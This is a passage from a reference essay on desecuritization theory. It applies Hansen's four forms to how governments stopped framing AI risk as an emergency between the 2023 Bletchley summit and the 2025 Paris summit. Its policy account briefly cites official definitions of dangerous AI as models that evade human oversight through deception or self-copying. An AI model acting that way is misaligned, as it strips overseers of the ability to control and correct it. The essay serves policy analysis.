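# Desecuritization of AI risk after the 2025 Paris summit

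## What is desecuritization, and what are its four forms?

Desecuritization is the movement of an issue out of emergency politics, in which a government treats something as a threat to survival and claims exceptional powers to deal with it. In the original definition, the issue then passes into normal politics, where it is handled through open debate, bargaining, budgets and ordinary law. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have applied it to minority rights, Arctic diplomacy, environmental policy and the aftermath of civil war. It also seems to fit a recent change in how governments talk about artificial intelligence. In 2023 several governments spoke of advanced AI as a possible catastrophe that called for exceptional action, but from the Paris summit of February 2025 onward they spoke mainly of investment, adoption and competition.

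Calling that change a desecuritization explains little by itself, because an issue can leave security politics when somebody solves the problem or when the people with most to lose no longer get a hearing. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) distinguishes four ways an issue can leave. Her typology only makes sense in light of the theory she was repairing, so this section begins with that theory.

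### How an issue becomes a security issue

The vocabulary of desecuritization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen. In the school's main text, *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treat security as a particular type of politics that can cover subjects well outside military affairs. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes the dispute behind this approach. As the Cold War ended, some scholars wanted to limit security studies to the use of force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver saw merit in the wider agenda but thought its supporters had not asked what makes any of these things a security problem.

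In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority calls it one. He proposed treating "security" as a speech act, like a bet, a promise or the naming of a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A state representative who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Securitization, in this sense, is presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary political rules.

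The 1998 book places public issues on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized, which de Wilde quotes in full in *Environmental Security Deconstructed*. Non-politicized issues are left alone by the state and are not publicly debated. Politicized issues are part of public policy and need government decisions and money. Issues are securitized when someone has claimed that they threaten existence and justify acting "outside the normal bounds of political procedure". In the textbook sense, desecuritization moves an issue from securitized to politicized. Much of the trouble with the concept comes from securitized issues that become non-politicized instead.

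Barack Obama's *Remarks on the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2014) illustrates the parts of securitization, and Baele and Thomson treat it as a clear case. Obama gave the speech that September in Atlanta at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. He called the epidemic "a potential threat to global security" if the affected countries broke down, said he had made it a national security priority two months earlier, and announced a military command center in Liberia under an army general. *Obama's Ebola response* (Neergaard, 2014) put the deployment at 3,000 military personnel.

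Obama is the securitizing actor, and his speech is the securitizing move, an attempt to present an issue as an existential threat, whether or not it succeeds. The referent object is the thing the speaker says is in danger and needs protection. Obama spoke of states that might collapse and of the security of the world, which makes a military response easier to justify than if he had spoken only of the sick, whom a health ministry might look after.

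Securitization also depends on an audience, the people whose acceptance the speaker needs. If they refuse, the speaker has made only a securitizing move, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains. Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), define securitization as a successful speech act that produces an "intersubjective understanding", or shared view, of the threat. It is less clear who counts as the audience. Enhager's *Spaces of desecuritisation* notes that it may be a parliament that has to approve a deployment, a public whose support a measure needs, or an allied state. For Ebola, the obvious candidate is the American public. Neergaard reported doubt about whether the help was large enough and would come in time, a doubt people raise once they have accepted the emergency.

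Securitization comes in degrees, although the scale has only three categories. In the example, a president who orders troops to run logistics for an aid effort stretches the rules only a little, and less than the governments that imposed curfews and lockdowns in 2020 while their leaders spoke of war against a virus.

The Copenhagen School studies what follows politically from labeling something a security threat, not whether the danger is real. Ebola killed people regardless of the label. De Wilde observes that every securitization starts one debate about the underlying risk and another about the response. He adds that desecuritization can happen because priorities have changed, even if risk assessments have not. A government that stops treating a danger as an emergency may therefore have learned that the danger was smaller than it feared, or it may have learned nothing new about it.

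### Détente and the preference for less security

Wæver worked out these ideas while thinking about Europe between 1960 and 1990, particularly détente, the policy of easing tension between the Western and Soviet blocs. Eastern European regimes regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. By calling a challenge a security matter, they could justify any means of stopping it, including, as a last resort, help from what Wæver calls "friends with tanks". Reformers therefore had to find changes that would not set off that response. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges, which a regime could meet by the ordinary means of politics, economics and culture.

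Western governments reassured the Eastern regimes in order to change them. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor who led the opening to the East, spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. The reasoning was that a regime that felt recognized would have fewer excuses for repression, and so would leave more room for political struggle at home. Wæver reads the long East-West negotiations over human rights as an argument about where ordinary contact ended and intervention began, and so about how often a regime could properly invoke security. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

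Wæver describes what happened in 1989 as the failure of a speech act. In earlier crises, a new leader had stepped forward, called for order and regained the loyalty of the elite. This time nobody wanted to make the call, and the security claim failed from within. He did not claim that détente brought down the regimes, only that it had at most helped create the conditions for their fall. Hansen, who went back to Wæver's writings of the late 1980s, found him even more cautious then. He thought that the East-West conflict should be managed, not solved, and that a country leaving its alliance unilaterally would damage détente.

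This history led the school to prefer desecuritization in general. Baele and Thomson report that the 1998 book calls it the "optimal long range option", and that Wæver later argued that securitization has anti-democratic effects and feeds conflict and escalation between states. His 1995 essay makes a third argument, using the environment as an example. People who call pollution a security problem hope to gain urgency and money, but they also bring in the habits of thought that come with the word. People who think in terms of security look to a centralized state for defense and expect the threat to come from someone else, usually abroad, so they overlook their own country's contribution. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as part of economic policy, where producers, consumers and tax officials could include environmental costs in their accounts.

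The preference for desecuritization holds other things being equal. Wæver allowed that some prospects are bad enough for a responsible person to securitize "in order to block the worst". Scholars still dispute whether leaving emergency politics is generally desirable.

Announcing that an issue is no longer a threat does not desecuritize it. Hansen, following Wæver, points out that a speaker who says "I hereby declare this issue to no longer be a threat" is still using the language of threats and asking listeners to judge the matter as one of danger and safety. Wæver defines insecurity as having a security problem and no response to it, and security as having the same problem with a response. A minister who assures the public that a danger is under control has moved from insecurity to security, but the problem is still a security problem. The issue is desecuritized only in a third condition,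 where nobody thinks of it in those terms at all.

Speech acts can contribute to desecuritization, but no single act desecuritizes an issue in the way that a single act can securitize one. Desecuritization happens through a change of vocabulary. Hansen finds an example in Claudia Aradau's work on sex trafficking. "Victims" and "migrants" are both established terms in security discussions of trafficking. Aradau proposed speaking of "workers" instead, which shifts the discussion to wages, contracts and rights. On Hansen's account, the new way of speaking helps make the other party unthreatening, rather than following from a prior agreement that they are harmless.

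Historians can often date a securitization by pointing to a speech, but there may be no such document for a desecuritization. A change of vocabulary can also mislead. Hansen warns that actors may moderate their language without changing their practice. For example, politicians may say that migrants would be "better helped in their own environments" and still keep a heavily policed border. Other security arrangements are so settled that nobody needs to defend them aloud. De Wilde gives the example of fire brigades, police forces and armies, which hold standing emergency powers while legislatures debate their budgets and working hours like any other public expense. Establishing whether an issue has left emergency politics therefore requires looking at powers, money and institutions as well as words.

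### Friends, enemies and the public sphere

By the time Hansen wrote, scholars were using "desecuritization" for quite different events. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat used it for a country that exchanged one set of enemies for another. Kristian Åtland used it for an issue that returned to normal politics without a new threat taking its place. Megan MacKenzie used it for something harmful, the exclusion of women from help that men received. Earlier classifications had not captured this variety. According to Enhager's summary, Wæver listed three ways to desecuritize in 2000: avoid the language of security, manage an issue so that it does not start a spiral of mutual fear, or move an already securitized issue back into normal politics. Critics objected that the first two keep things from becoming security issues but do nothing for those that already are. Scholars also disagree over whether issues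 fade out of security or somebody has to move them.

Hansen asked what each use of "desecuritization" assumed about politics, without judging which use was correct. She found that these assumptions differed along two dimensions.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that a political community cannot exist without a distinction between friend and enemy. On this view, a state can change its enemies but cannot do without them, so desecuritization is never complete. If Schmitt is wrong, former enemies can become something else, as the Soviet Union did for the West when the Cold War ended.

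The other is the public sphere, where people can argue about a matter and have some effect on it. Here the school draws on Hannah Arendt, who saw politics as equals debating and acting together. Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, show that these rival ideas of politics run through the whole field, and that security stands apart by its appeal to survival, urgency and extraordinary measures. Securitization shrinks the public sphere by taking decisions out of debate and, less obviously, by giving governments a right to withhold information. Citizens who might want an emergency to end may never learn what they would need to know to ask for that.

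The two dimensions can change independently. A government may make peace with an enemy without telling its own people, or open a public debate about an adversary whom everyone still fears. The dimensions also suit some dangers better than others. Wæver observed that environmental threats are mostly unintentional, so they don't involve the contest of wills that security has traditionally been about. A flood or a virus is not an enemy that a government can befriend, so the analysis has to rely more on the state of public debate.

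### Stabilization

Hansen calls her first form "change through stabilization", after Wæver's phrase for détente. The parties stop describing an issue in security terms, but the larger conflict that made it a security issue stays in the background. The change is slow and depends on each side recognizing the other as legitimate. The two sides remain enemies of a kind but can deal with each other normally, and the public sphere widens as far as the truce allows. Because the conflict persists, the issue may return to security politics, a process called resecuritization.

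Détente is her model case, and she finds it ironic that later writers hardly used the form for which Wæver had invented the concept. Most people thought the Cold War conflict was insoluble, but its parties could still accept each other's existence. The War on Terror, which she considers as a possible successor, did not allow for comparable acceptance. When Western governments spoke of leaving Afghanistan and Iraq, they said that local forces could now take over the job, not that they had come to accept al-Qaeda.

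Hansen does find the form on a smaller scale, among the Hungarian minorities in the states around Hungary. Their history after the Cold War can be read as a success, in which the European Union pressed countries that hoped to join to settle minority questions, and the questions went away. Hansen also offers a less optimistic reading, in which the issue had only receded and would stay quiet as long as both sides kept accommodating each other. Early in 2011, Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighboring countries, and Slovakia saw the step as nationalist or worse. This favors the second reading, though a few years earlier an observer could reasonably have chosen the first.

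Hansen worries that stabilization is conservative. Calming a conflict requires reassuring the people who hold power on the other side, who may hold it illegitimately. Wæver knew that critics could accuse him of respecting the "security interests" of Eastern rulers. Even someone who adopts the policy as a tactic, with no sympathy for the regime, has to ask whether its short- and medium-term consequences are defensible for the people who live under that regime. The hope is that politics, once it has a little room, will go further than the rulers intended, but it may not.

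### Replacement

Under replacement one issue leaves security politics while another enters it. The total amount of security talk need not fall at all.

Aras and Polat found that Turkey had desecuritized its relations with Syria and Iran while other matters, including northern Iraq, were becoming security issues. Pinar Bilgin made a related argument about Turkey's transformation after 1999. In her account, reform came about because certain groups in Turkish society used security language themselves, framing other problems as threats and membership of the European Union as the solution, and not because security language was in general retreat.

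Scholars disagree about whether a new threat always replaces the old one. Andreas Behnke, who follows Schmitt, thinks it does. He argues that old threats lose their hold on the imagination and stronger images replace them, because a community needs an enemy to know itself. Bilgin claims only that this happened in Turkey. Hansen leaves the general question open. She notes that the Copenhagen School never said a society could live without securitization, and that several of the post-structuralist writers Behnke cites in support had looked for ways past the opposition of self and other. To classify an actual case, it is enough to show that a second issue entered security politics as the first one left, and that the two changes were connected.

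Hansen's normative question is whether the new securitization differs in kind from the old one or merely presents another country or group as the threat. Her example of a difference in kind is Wæver's account of European integration, in which Europe is held together by the threat of its own past. Politicians still use fear of a return to the wars of the twentieth century to close off options. But that fear is not directed at a foreign people, it encourages some self-examination, and it makes it harder for European states to securitize one another. Exchanging Syria for northern Iraq as the threat has none of those merits. Even in the European case, Hansen questions whether a threat so unlike an enemy can hold a political community together.

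### Rearticulation

In rearticulation, someone offers a political solution to the threats and grievances that made the issue a security matter, and the issue moves into ordinary politics as a result. No conflict remains in the background, and no new enemy replaces the old one. At its fullest, rearticulation changes how the parties see themselves and one another, so that their relations no longer depend on the distinction between friend and enemy.

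Hansen gives two examples of rearticulation. The first is the Murmansk Initiative on relations between Arctic states, which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev launched in 1987. Åtland describes it as an attempt to take non-military issues off the Soviet national security agenda and return them to normal politics. Hansen counts it as rearticulation because it was part of Gorbachev's recasting of the whole East-West conflict; a gesture on Arctic affairs alone would look much more like détente. Her second example is the border between Denmark and Germany, over which the two sides went to war in the mid-nineteenth century. A 1920 referendum and the minority policies that each country adopted afterwards turned the border into a political question, and by now it is arguably not even that. The minorities on either side did not look for new threats to their identity once the old one had gone.

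Hansen notes that a lack of alternatives, as well as good sense, helped produce these settlements. Gorbachev led a state that was going bankrupt economically and politically. Germany in 1920 had just lost a world war, and a referendum may have been the least bad outcome available. A settlement reached under such constraints can still be real, so rearticulation does not require every party to have chosen it freely.

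Although rearticulation looks like the form everyone should want, Hansen asks whether the solution is stable and whether we want people to regard the issue as resolved. No conflict is over for good, since later politicians can always draw on history to revive it. Someone who announces a solution may also have left the original grievances untouched, which is closer to silencing than to rearticulation. The only way to find out is to compare each grievance with what the settlement provides.

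### Silencing

In the last form, an issue is no longer treated as a matter of security or politics. This depoliticization removes it from public debate and decision, and the people who may be in danger lose the means of saying so.

MacKenzie studied Sierra Leone after its civil war, in which women had served among the fighters. When the international community and its local partners planned the peace, they described these women as "abductees, camp followers, domestic workers, and sex slaves". They saw male ex-combatants as a danger because they associated them with a possible return to war, so programs to bring the men back into civilian life received funding. The women were not seen as a threat and did not get this support. MacKenzie calls their treatment desecuritization, though it was clearly not the benign process the Copenhagen School had in mind.

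It is debatable whether this form counts as desecuritization, and Hansen says that it stretches the theory more than any other. In the original definition, an issue leaves emergency mode for "the normal bargaining process of the political sphere", but the women of Sierra Leone never reached that process. Also, if every matter that fails to register as a security issue counted as desecuritized, the concept would cover nearly everything and explain nothing. Hansen answers this objection by pointing to the history of the case. During the war the women belonged to the security categories of "combatants" and "armed forces", and officials later took them out, which is different from never having been on the agenda. This answer is persuasive for Sierra Leone, but anyone applying the term elsewhere has to show that the issue was part of security politics before saying that silence removed it.

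Hansen's normative questions here are about the theory itself. The Copenhagen School pictures normal politics as bargaining and persuasion, and Hansen asks what this assumes about the person who is supposed to bargain. Someone whom everybody has classified as a victim has trouble entering as a party with claims, and the theory has little to offer when bargaining and persuasion fail.

Depoliticization may still have its uses. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS, after which officials treat the disease as a technical matter and keep it out of public argument, partly to avoid reviving fear of the people who carry it. She calls this a possible "strategic time-out". She contrasts it with postwar Yugoslavia, where the authorities for decades suppressed discussion of atrocities by Serbian and Croatian forces during the Second World War. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, nationalist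 politicians used that silence to present the other side as a mortal threat. Hansen is wary of the popular idea that communism had "frozen" old hatreds, because it treats the identities as fixed, but the example does suggest that a silenced issue can return in a worse form than one people had been free to argue about.

### Mixed cases

The four forms are ideal types, deliberately simplified descriptions to compare with real cases. Hansen expects actual cases to combine two or more of them. She uses the forms to describe what a theorist believes about politics in general, to trace how a particular issue develops, and to raise moral questions about that development. Mixing these purposes causes confusion. For example, someone who agrees with Behnke that societies always need enemies can still accept that Denmark and Germany truly settled their border, while expecting a new threat to appear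 elsewhere. Evidence about one border cannot refute a view about all politics, and Hansen says explicitly that the forms in their general sense cannot be tested empirically.

The claim that a particular case fits one of the four forms can be checked against evidence. Given the literature at the time, Hansen thought it unlikely that anyone would find a desecuritization that the four could not describe, though she left room for later studies to blur the distinctions between the types or add new ones.

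### A test for classifying cases

Hansen gives definitions and examples but no procedure for applying them. The following test, which is this reference's own, turns her four definitions into questions about the record of a case. It applies only to issues that had entered emergency politics, because desecuritization means moving an issue out of it.

1. Was the threat resolved? Look for a settlement, a remedy or a new finding that answers the original fear, and compare it with what people said they were afraid of. A yes indicates rearticulation. A speaker's assurance that the danger has passed is not enough.
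2. Was another threat put in its place? Look for a second issue that took over the language of survival, the exceptional powers or the money at about the same time. A yes indicates replacement.
3. Does the old conflict remain in the background? Look for parties who have softened their language but kept their positions, and for institutions that could resume the emergency at short notice. A yes indicates stabilization. Where the danger has no adversary behind it, as with an epidemic, the question concerns the unsettled dispute over how serious it is and what to do about it, which is a looser use of the form than Hansen's.
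4. Can the people at risk still raise the issue? Look for whether they have standing in the places where officials decide, and whether anyone has to answer them. A no indicates silencing.

All four questions need an answer, because a yes to one does not rule out the others. The answers can also change over time. The case of the Hungarian minorities might have looked like rearticulation in 2005 and would have looked like stabilization in 2011.

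Sierra Leone is a good test because some of the forms fit it better than others. The threat was not resolved. The war had ended, but officials still treated its return as a danger, and the help for former fighters that this fear prompted did not reach the women. Replacement is a poor description too, because officials had not found a new threat. Male ex-combatants had already been a security concern during the war, and officials kept them in that category while dropping the women. Stabilization partly fits the women's case, since security language about them stopped while the possibility of war persisted. But nobody had reached an accommodation with them as a recognized party, and détente worked because of such recognition.

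The answer to the last question decides how to classify the case. Because the plans treated the women as victims, they had no standing as former soldiers to ask for what former soldiers received. This is silencing, with a trace of stabilization. The classification would change if there were records of women negotiating over the reintegration programs as ex-combatants, because they would then have been taking part in politics, even if they got nothing they asked for.

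## Was AI risk treated as an emergency before Paris?

AI risk could be desecuritized only if it had first been treated as an emergency, and the alarm of 2023 is not enough to show that it was. Scientists, company heads and some politicians warned that advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. Governments responded with declarations, research institutes, reporting rules and voluntary agreements, and one can reasonably doubt that any of these went beyond ordinary politics.

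### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

The most explicit securitizing move came from outside government. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures, exceptional or otherwise. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The referent object was humanity. Copenhagen School writers had already considered threats on that scale as macrosecuritization, as Hobson's *Existential security* (2023) notes.

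Only states can suspend the ordinary rules, so governments were the audience that mattered for the signatories' warning. Some leaders took it up. In a critical review of research on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Two months later, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the meeting moved long-term risks to the front of the discussion, amid some controversy.

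Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and said it was "especially urgent" to understand the danger better. They were concerned about both deliberate misuse, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and systems that people might fail to control.

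Their language was still milder than the scientists'. The declaration does not use the word "extinction". It opens with AI's opportunities, recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and left each country free to classify risks under its own laws. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the result as a political commitment to cooperate and to build a shared scientific understanding. Even the UK government, which hosted the summit, distanced itself somewhat from the gloomier material. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit on capabilities and risks, carries a notice that it does not represent government policy.

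Other audiences were harder to persuade. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. But on the eve of the summit, more than a hundred civil society organizations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, objecting to industry's influence and the neglect of existing harms. In California, the center helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed mandatory safety tests and legal liability on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues count the bill as evidence that the extinction story was shaping policy. The story did shape the bill's drafting, but the veto also shows that acceptance was limited, because the measures it blocked were well short of extraordinary.

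### Institutes, promises and a borrowed emergency

Britain and the United States announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies that test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None had regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, and the American one had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff.

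At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the "voluntary commitments" reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the agreement and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit,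 though twenty had made the commitment by then.

Governments set themselves a similar task in Seoul, where 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Proposals were due for discussion before the summit in France. Their examples of severe risk were models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

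The measure closest to emergency politics was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", which *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines as a broadly capable model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples include a model that escapes human control through deception. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing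 clusters also had to report the clusters.

Biden drew the authority for these reports from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. This let him impose a new duty on private companies without a vote in Congress. He relied on a national emergency for a further set of rules, under which American cloud providers would have to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could use all the president's emergency economic powers to carry out these rules.

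The emergency, however, concerned malicious cyber activity rather than AI. In the White House's letter to Congress (2023), which accompanied the order, Biden traced the emergency to an April 2015 declaration and called this cyber activity "an unusual and extraordinary threat". AI was relevant because foreign hackers might train and use it. Even then, Biden instructed the Secretary to propose regulations, the usual first step in American rulemaking. His successor revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, three weeks before the Paris summit opened.

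The referent object had changed. The scientists wanted to protect humanity, while the one measure backed by emergency law protected the security, economy and public health of the United States.

### Threat, risk and routine in official language

Two studies of policy language help show how far AI risk was treated as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 25 speech acts from US government bodies, technical experts and organizations, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often the codes appeared and which appeared together, and then read the passages in context.

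They distinguish two ways of talking about security. A threat-based text describes direct harm to something valued, often by a named adversary, and so justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. A risk-based text describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. If a speaker does neither and instead weighs AI against other goods, the text belongs to normal politics.

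Most of the regulatory language was about risk. Across the corpus, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. In the Biden order, regulation made up 20.32 percent of all codings and militarization 1.60 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.34 percent and militarization 10.67 percent, and the report referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore class the order as risk-based and the commission's report as threat-based.

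This comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest. A president instructing agencies will write about regulation, and a national security commission will write about armed forces, however dangerous either thinks AI is. The texts also come from different years, 2023 and 2019. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of the contrast to institutional mandates, and they consider a difference between the first Trump administration and Biden's possible but unproven.

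They class the extinction statement as threat-based because its signatories named a danger to human survival and listed it alongside nuclear war. That seems right for the danger it describes, but less so for the remedy, since a "global priority" could mean anything from a research budget to a worldwide ban. They place a State Department statement from September 2024 in normal politics, as it named no threat, no adversary and nothing in need of protection. This one text doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to date the whole change to Paris.

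Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest why the focus shifted from humanity to the nation, citing Nathan Sears's argument that attempts to securitize threats to all of humanity have failed because rival great powers put their own security first. A nation also has a clearer adversary than humanity does, which makes it a more durable referent object. Protecting the nation need not conflict with protecting humanity. A state that fears AI-designed biological weapons may require safeguards that protect everyone, but a state that mainly fears losing a race will be less cautious and harder to reach an agreement with.

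Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined how governments used the word "safety" when they wrote it into policy. They gathered EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, the Biden order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction they built a semantic network, a map that links terms appearing unusually often within the same fifteen-word stretch. They scored each link by comparing how often the two terms occurred together with how often they would by chance. A score of zero means they occur together no more often than chance, and one means they always occur together.

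In the European texts, the closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" (0.52), and the most influential terms in the network concerned certification. In the American texts, the closest neighbor was "robustness" (0.38), and influence was spread across sectors such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, where the single word *anquan* covers both safety and security, the closest neighbor was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that each government responded to a common alarm according to its own administrative habits. The EU certifies AI as a product, the United States tries to make it a reliable system, and China manages it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

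The American result rests on very little text. "Robustness" appears in only fifteen of the fifteen-word windows, which a single use of the word would produce if the window advances one word at a time. A larger problem for the question of securitization is that Guo and Zhang assume the major governments had securitized AI and interpret the routine as what followed. Their networks cannot confirm this sequence, because the corpus contains nothing from before 2023 and combines all the years it covers. European lawmakers who put safety next to health may have been extending product law without ever having treated AI as an emergency. Words for threat rank near the top of the list only in the Chinese texts.

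### Was there anything to desecuritize?

All this supports a serious objection that AI risk never fully became a security issue and so could not stop being one. The Bletchley signatories accepted no binding duty, the institutes could not compel anyone, and the companies in Seoul set their own thresholds. Britain did not regulate the development of frontier AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the American reporting duties fit within normal politics, since regulators of medicines and aircraft routinely demand as much. They think compulsory registration and government control of every system above a certain capability would probably have required securitization. Neither Washington nor London introduced either measure. On this reading, the campaign of 2023 was a securitizing move that failed, and governments merely became more open at the Paris summit about not accepting it.

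The objection is right about most of the individual measures. It is less convincing about the audience, which can accept exceptional measures in principle before anyone uses them. At Bletchley, governments endorsed the claim that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, they agreed that some capabilities might be too dangerous without safeguards and began work on where to set the thresholds. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a scheme in which normal politics trades one good against another. A threshold beyond which a company must not build a model, however profitable or useful it would be, rules out that kind of trade. The companies' commitment was voluntary and they set the thresholds themselves, so this was a weak form of exception, but ordinary product regulation does not usually begin with a promise that could mean never building the product.

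The Biden order is also hard to fit entirely within normal politics. Reporting duties are routine, but imposing them through a defense statute is less so. The rules for cloud providers also relied on a declared emergency, although it was an older one about a different issue.

AI risk before Paris is best described as partly securitized. Governments had accepted in their declarations that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and for that reason they backed new institutes and a program of work on thresholds, but not emergency powers. The few measures that drew on defense or emergency law came from national security fears about cyberattacks, weapons and foreign access to computing. A government could keep those measures even if it abandoned the claim about catastrophe, so the claim and the national security measures need separate accounts.

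Desecuritization applies here only where governments that had endorsed the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe dropped it and then dismantled, weakened or repurposed what they had built on it. A government that stopped repeating a warning it had never acted on is better described as an audience that lost interest. The distinction matters most for silencing, since Hansen requires that an issue first belonged to security politics. Loss of human control over AI meets that condition to a modest degree, because it appears in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statement and the Biden order's definition of a dangerous model.

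## What happened to AI risk at the Paris summit?

The third summit in the series opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on February 10, 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. Britain had called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. Many of the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 came to Paris, and most of them had signed a text without such a warning by the end of the second day. The organizers, speakers and drafters each handled AI risk somewhat differently, so the missing warning alone is not enough to determine which of Hansen's forms of desecuritization applies.

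### From safety to action

The organizers presented the renamed summit as a continuation of the earlier ones. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Emmanuel Macron listed four priorities. The first was trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", and the others were sharing the benefits, guaranteeing independent access to AI resources and designing an inclusive system of international governance. The risks he mentioned were to the reliability of information, the protection of rights and access to the technology.

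AI risk had dominated the Bletchley summit, but in Paris it was only part of one of the five themes. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists these as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The week began with a scientific conference and a weekend of cultural events. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attended a forum on February 10. The heads of state and government met the next day, while investors and firms held a Business Day elsewhere in the city.

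The trust track, as described in the press kit, still covered part of the Bletchley agenda. The kit promised work on cybersecurity and on "serious risks that could result from malicious use", and said the summit would review the safety commitments that leading companies had made. It also announced a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would work through crises involving AI systems. The description of the track does not mention loss of human control, the other half of the Bletchley warning.

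The organizers repeatedly contrasted science fiction with reality. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, did so in the press kit and again at the opening, where she said it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI" (Xinhua, *AI action summit opens in Paris*, 2025). Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI.

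Someone who calls a risk unlikely can be asked for evidence, but calling it science fiction implies that ministers need not discuss it at all. Bouverot may have meant something milder. Five days before the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she spoke to French deputies about public unease in general, saying that training and experiment would reduce people's fears and show them a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and attended the summit, heard a narrower message. He wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that from the opening address onward, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

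### The speeches and the money

Macron closed the first day with a speech aimed at investors. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign sources, for data centers, computing capacity and partnerships with French companies (Macron, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He thought the sum was comparable to recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two markets. The National's *Razzle dazzle time for AI in Paris as Macron goes deepfake* (2025) quoted him calling it the French equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that Donald Trump had announced in January. France has about a fifth of the American population, so the comparison roughly holds, although both figures were promises. The same column said up to $50 billion of the French total would come from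 the United Arab Emirates.

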